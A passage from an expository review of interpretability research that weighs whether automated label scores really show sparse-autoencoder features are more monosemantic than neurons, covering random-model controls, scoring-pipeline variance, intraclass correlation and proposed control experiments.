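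In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. The first version was the model before any training. For the second, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features per autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing.

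In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower, which matches the earlier result for one layer. Heap and colleagues report similar curves for detection, so the choice of fuzzing probably doesn't explain the overlap.

Dictionary size may explain why the results differ. Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary with 4,096 features. Heap and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 262,000 for the largest model. This is more than five times the number of tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so there is room for a separate feature for every common token. Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rose with model size because features in larger dictionaries are more specific.

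In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so two instances of "blue" had unrelated vectors. Scores fell to about chance, which shows how much they depend on token identity. When the weights are random but each token keeps the same vector, an autoencoder can still find a direction for "blue", and an explainer can easily label it.

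To check whether the features themselves differed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σₜ πₜ ln πₜ

where πₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on one token. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, but it tended to stay lower in the random ones. The trained models therefore had more complex features in their later layers, although the label scores were similar.

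Entropy doesn't measure polysemanticity either. A feature that responds equally to "blue" and "parliament" has an entropy of 0.69, while one that responds equally to a thousand Korean tokens has an entropy of 6.9, even though Korean text is arguably a single concept.

Heap and colleagues conclude that label scores are useful but insufficient, and that researchers should routinely include randomised models for comparison. They suggest that an autoencoder trained on a random network could still describe something real about the text, which may already contain many rare properties in superposition that the network preserves or even amplifies. They therefore don't claim that dictionary features are meaningless. They also note that in chess, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Rare things in language, such as unusual words, often have their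 own meaning, which isn't necessarily true of chess positions.

This is a serious objection to reading high scores as evidence that a model has learned certain concepts, but it is a weaker objection to claims of monosemanticity. A feature that fires only on "blue" responds to one concept whether or not the network has learned anything, so its high score is not misleading about monosemanticity. But such a feature is a much smaller achievement than "monosemantic" usually suggests. It also couldn't meet the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues, which also requires concepts to affect the model's behaviour, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to affect.

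Heap and colleagues didn't score the neurons of the random models, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the gap between neurons and features also appears in those models. If it does, much of the published gap may come from the autoencoder's ability to recover individual tokens. Paulo and colleagues tested a different control, an untrained autoencoder, and scores fell almost to the level of guessing. The two results suggest that training the autoencoder raises label scores more than training the language model does.

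### Neurons that score higher than features

Kopf and colleagues scored both neurons and dictionary features in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* and found the usual gap reversed. The table adds a labelling method and a measure to the GPT-2 XL results discussed earlier. The method, Output-Centric, gives each unit one label. The measure, activation difference, is the unit's average activation on texts written for the label minus its average on control texts, divided by the standard deviation on the control texts.

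| Units | PRISM, best of five (AUC) | PRISM, mean of five (AUC) | Output-Centric (AUC) | PRISM, best of five (activation difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | Not available | 2.98 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.24 |
| Features, GPT-2 small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 6.01 |
| Features, Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 5.26 |

On PRISM's best-of-five AUC, GPT-2 XL's neurons score about 0.3 higher than the two sets of features. This doesn't show that neurons are more monosemantic, because no model in the table has scores for both kinds of unit. Differences between models could account for much of the gap, since GPT-2 XL's neurons differ from Llama's by 0.14, and Llama's neurons differ from GPT-2 small's features by the same amount. With Output-Centric labels, the features score slightly higher than Llama's neurons. Features also do better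 on the activation difference, but it varies so much from unit to unit that the averages are unreliable.

PRISM samples excerpts from the top 1% of 512-token texts, which also works badly for units that rarely fire. If a feature fires on one token in a million, only about 0.05% of the texts contain a firing. The feature would then not fire on about 95% of PRISM's sample, and some of the five groups could consist almost entirely of such texts. Even a feature that fires ten times as often would not fire on about half the sample. Neurons with smooth activation functions avoid this problem because they have some activation on nearly every text.

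The scoring formula may put features at a further disadvantage. As printed, it counts a pair of texts as a success only if the text written for the label produces the higher activation, so a tie counts as a failure. Exact ties are rare for neurons but common for dictionary features, which are often at exactly zero on both texts. Suppose a feature fires on half of the texts written for a correct label and on none of the control texts. The formula gives it a score of 0.50, while the usual AUC, which counts each tie as half a success, would give it 0.75.

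PRISM's labels for Gemma average 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.46. If ties counted as half, even irrelevant labels should average about 0.50. Uncounted ties are a simpler explanation for the low average than labels that are worse than irrelevant. The reversed gap is therefore poor evidence about polysemanticity, though it does show that the choice of sampling and scoring can change which kind of unit appears easier to describe.

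### How much the pipeline changes the scores

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the effect of such choices on dictionary features, in a paper presented at ICML 2026. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and varied four parts of the pipeline:

- the collection of text, which was the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
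- the excerpts, with five random draws of ten from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each original

They compared these effects with the effects of using three different autoencoder designs. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a measure called purity, which is high when the texts that most strongly activate a feature all express the concept in its label. The table shows the percentage of the variance in scores that came from each source, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

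| Measure | Text collection | Draw of excerpts | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

Some percentages in the paper's main text differ from these, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw of excerpts in simulation on Pythia, but with either set of figures the four pipeline choices together always contributed far more than the autoencoder design. A difference in scores between two dictionaries from different papers may therefore mostly reflect how the dictionaries were scored.

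The exact shares mean less, because they depend on which options the researchers tried. Including computer code among the text collections makes the choice of collection look more important than it would if they had compared two ordinary web collections. Van der Ben and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature that responds only to code may have good reason to score differently on Wikipedia and GitHub.

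The simulation and purity figures for excerpt draws look suspicious. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Each average covers a few hundred features and has a standard error of about 0.02, so independent draws for each feature couldn't produce such a range. Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps a set of test texts shared by all the features. The detection averages were much steadier, between 0.61 and 0.63.

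Scores for individual features were unstable even where the averages were not. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The study treats ICC values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. For detection across different draws, the ICC was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. For one feature, five draws produced almost identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A single score is therefore weak evidence about a single unit, whatever the score measures. However, the detection test used only ten activating and ten random excerpts per feature, and a test with 200 excerpts should give more consistent scores.

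Fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change, including paraphrasing, which should hardly affect them. The average fuzzing scores in this study were close to 0.55, and guessing gives 0.5, so there may have been few real differences between features. Heap and colleagues also relied mainly on fuzzing, but they compared averages over 100 features, which are much less noisy than individual scores.

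These results don't remove the gap between neurons and features. The largest difference between two autoencoder designs was 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores that Paulo and colleagues reported are roughly normally distributed, their medians and quartiles imply gaps between neurons and features of about 1.1 standard deviations for fuzzing in Gemma and 1.8 for detection in Llama. Paulo and colleagues also ran neurons and features through the same pipeline, so a generally harsh scorer would lower both averages.

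A comparison between neurons and features can be unfair even when both go through the same pipeline, because the same choice can affect them differently. Testing only on the strongest excerpts hides more of a neuron's triggers than a feature's, and averaging over long texts hurts features more. Van der Ben and colleagues compared dictionaries only with each other, so their results don't show how large these effects are. They also used one scorer and one layer per model.

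### Three replies in defence of the usual reading

People who take the score gap as evidence of monosemanticity can point to findings that don't depend on a language model's label scores. Human ratings are the most direct. In a blind test by Bricken and colleagues, a human rater scored features far higher than neurons, and a noisy language model scorer or a badly worded prompt can't explain that difference. Because the rater looked for a single interpretation, the ratings are evidence about the rows of the two-by-two table as well as the columns.

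The ratings are a weaker answer to the objection from random weights. A feature of a random network that fires only on "blue" would be easy to interpret, and could get 11 of the 14 points even if the tokens it promoted made no sense. The ratings are good evidence that that one-layer model's features were less mixed than its neurons, but they are little evidence about today's much larger models.

Another reply is that features still score higher than neurons when researchers keep only the most active neurons at each token. This answers the objection that features do better merely because few of them are active at once, but it doesn't answer the other objections. A feature with two nameable triggers still scores well if its label correctly lists both, and the comparison doesn't include a random network to show how much of the gap depends on training.

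Testing a unit's downstream effects answers the objection from random weights better. Bricken and colleagues tested whether labels could predict which next tokens a unit promotes, and feature labels did so better than neuron labels. In a random network, the promoted tokens should be unrelated to the label, so this test should distinguish a random network from a trained one.

Bağcı and colleagues more recently tested downstream effects in an image-captioning model. They identified the units that supported a concept such as "cake", changed those units' activations, and checked whether the new caption omitted the cake but kept the other objects. Their combined score multiplies the share of target concepts removed by the share of other concepts kept. At the best of 45 settings, this score was 23% for the original neurons, between 21% and 32% for four dictionaries, and 39% for DUNE subunits.

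Three of the four dictionaries did better than the neurons, so their features were somewhat easier to change without side effects, as one would expect if the features mixed fewer concepts. But the researchers changed groups of units together, and a group can have a precise effect even if each unit in it is mixed. For example, a neuron for cakes and trains and another for cakes and dogs both support "cake", and their roles for trains and dogs may not matter in a picture of a birthday party.

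The replies are strongest together. Human ratings test for mixing, sparsified neurons control for how many units are active at once, and downstream effects test whether the features matter to a trained model. No published comparison covered here applies all three to the same units of a large model. Dictionary features are probably less mixed than neurons on average, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a typical feature stands for one concept.

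### Controls for a comparison of neurons and features

A comparison could rule out most of the other explanations by adding the following controls.

| Other explanation for the gap | Control |
|---|---|
| The models or layers differ | Take neurons and features from the same place in the same model |
| Features fire less often | Match units by how often they fire, or keep only the most active neurons |
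| There are more features to choose from | Split neurons at random into the same number of units |
| The autoencoder recovers tokens that were already in the text | Score neurons and features in a random version of the model too |
| The sampling suits one kind of unit | Use several samples, including weak activations and near misses |
| The labels list several triggers | Count the triggers in each label and test them one at a time |
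| An average hides the most active features | Report dominant features separately, as Zhang and Wang do |

Bağcı and colleagues ran the random-split control on an image model. They measured the correlation between actual activations and those predicted from a single concept. Splitting neurons at random into eight times as many units raised this correlation from 10.5% to 13.4%, while splitting them with DUNE raised it to 34.1%. Having more units helped a little, but most of DUNE's gain came from how it divided the weights.

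For the random model, it isn't enough to check whether features score well. The useful quantity is how much of the gap appears only after training:

(features − neurons) in the trained model − (features − neurons) in the random model

If this value is near zero, the gap doesn't depend on anything the language model learned. A large positive value would mean that training makes features easier to describe relative to neurons, but it wouldn't show whether the features' labels name one concept or several.

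Researchers who want to call individual units monosemantic also need repeated scores. If the errors in separate draws are independent, the reliability of an average over k draws is

k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC)

Based on the detection results from van der Ben and colleagues, reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Larger tests should reduce these numbers. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every paper report at least its text collection, sampling method, number of draws, explainer and one measure of stability.

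Checking how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations can't replace these controls. Van der Ben and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) for the finding that autoencoders with good reconstruction and sparsity may still detect only a small subset of the true features.

The most direct control would be to include units built to be polysemantic. A researcher could add together the activations of two well-understood features, such as one for Arabic script and one for web addresses, to make a single unit with two known triggers. A few hundred of these merged units could go through the same explainer and scorer as the neurons and the original features. If the merged units scored much lower than the original features, the pipeline would be sensitive to mixing, and the size of the drop would help to interpret the gap between neurons and features. If they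 scored about as well, perhaps because the explainer had correctly listed both triggers, a high score from that pipeline wouldn't be evidence of monosemanticity.
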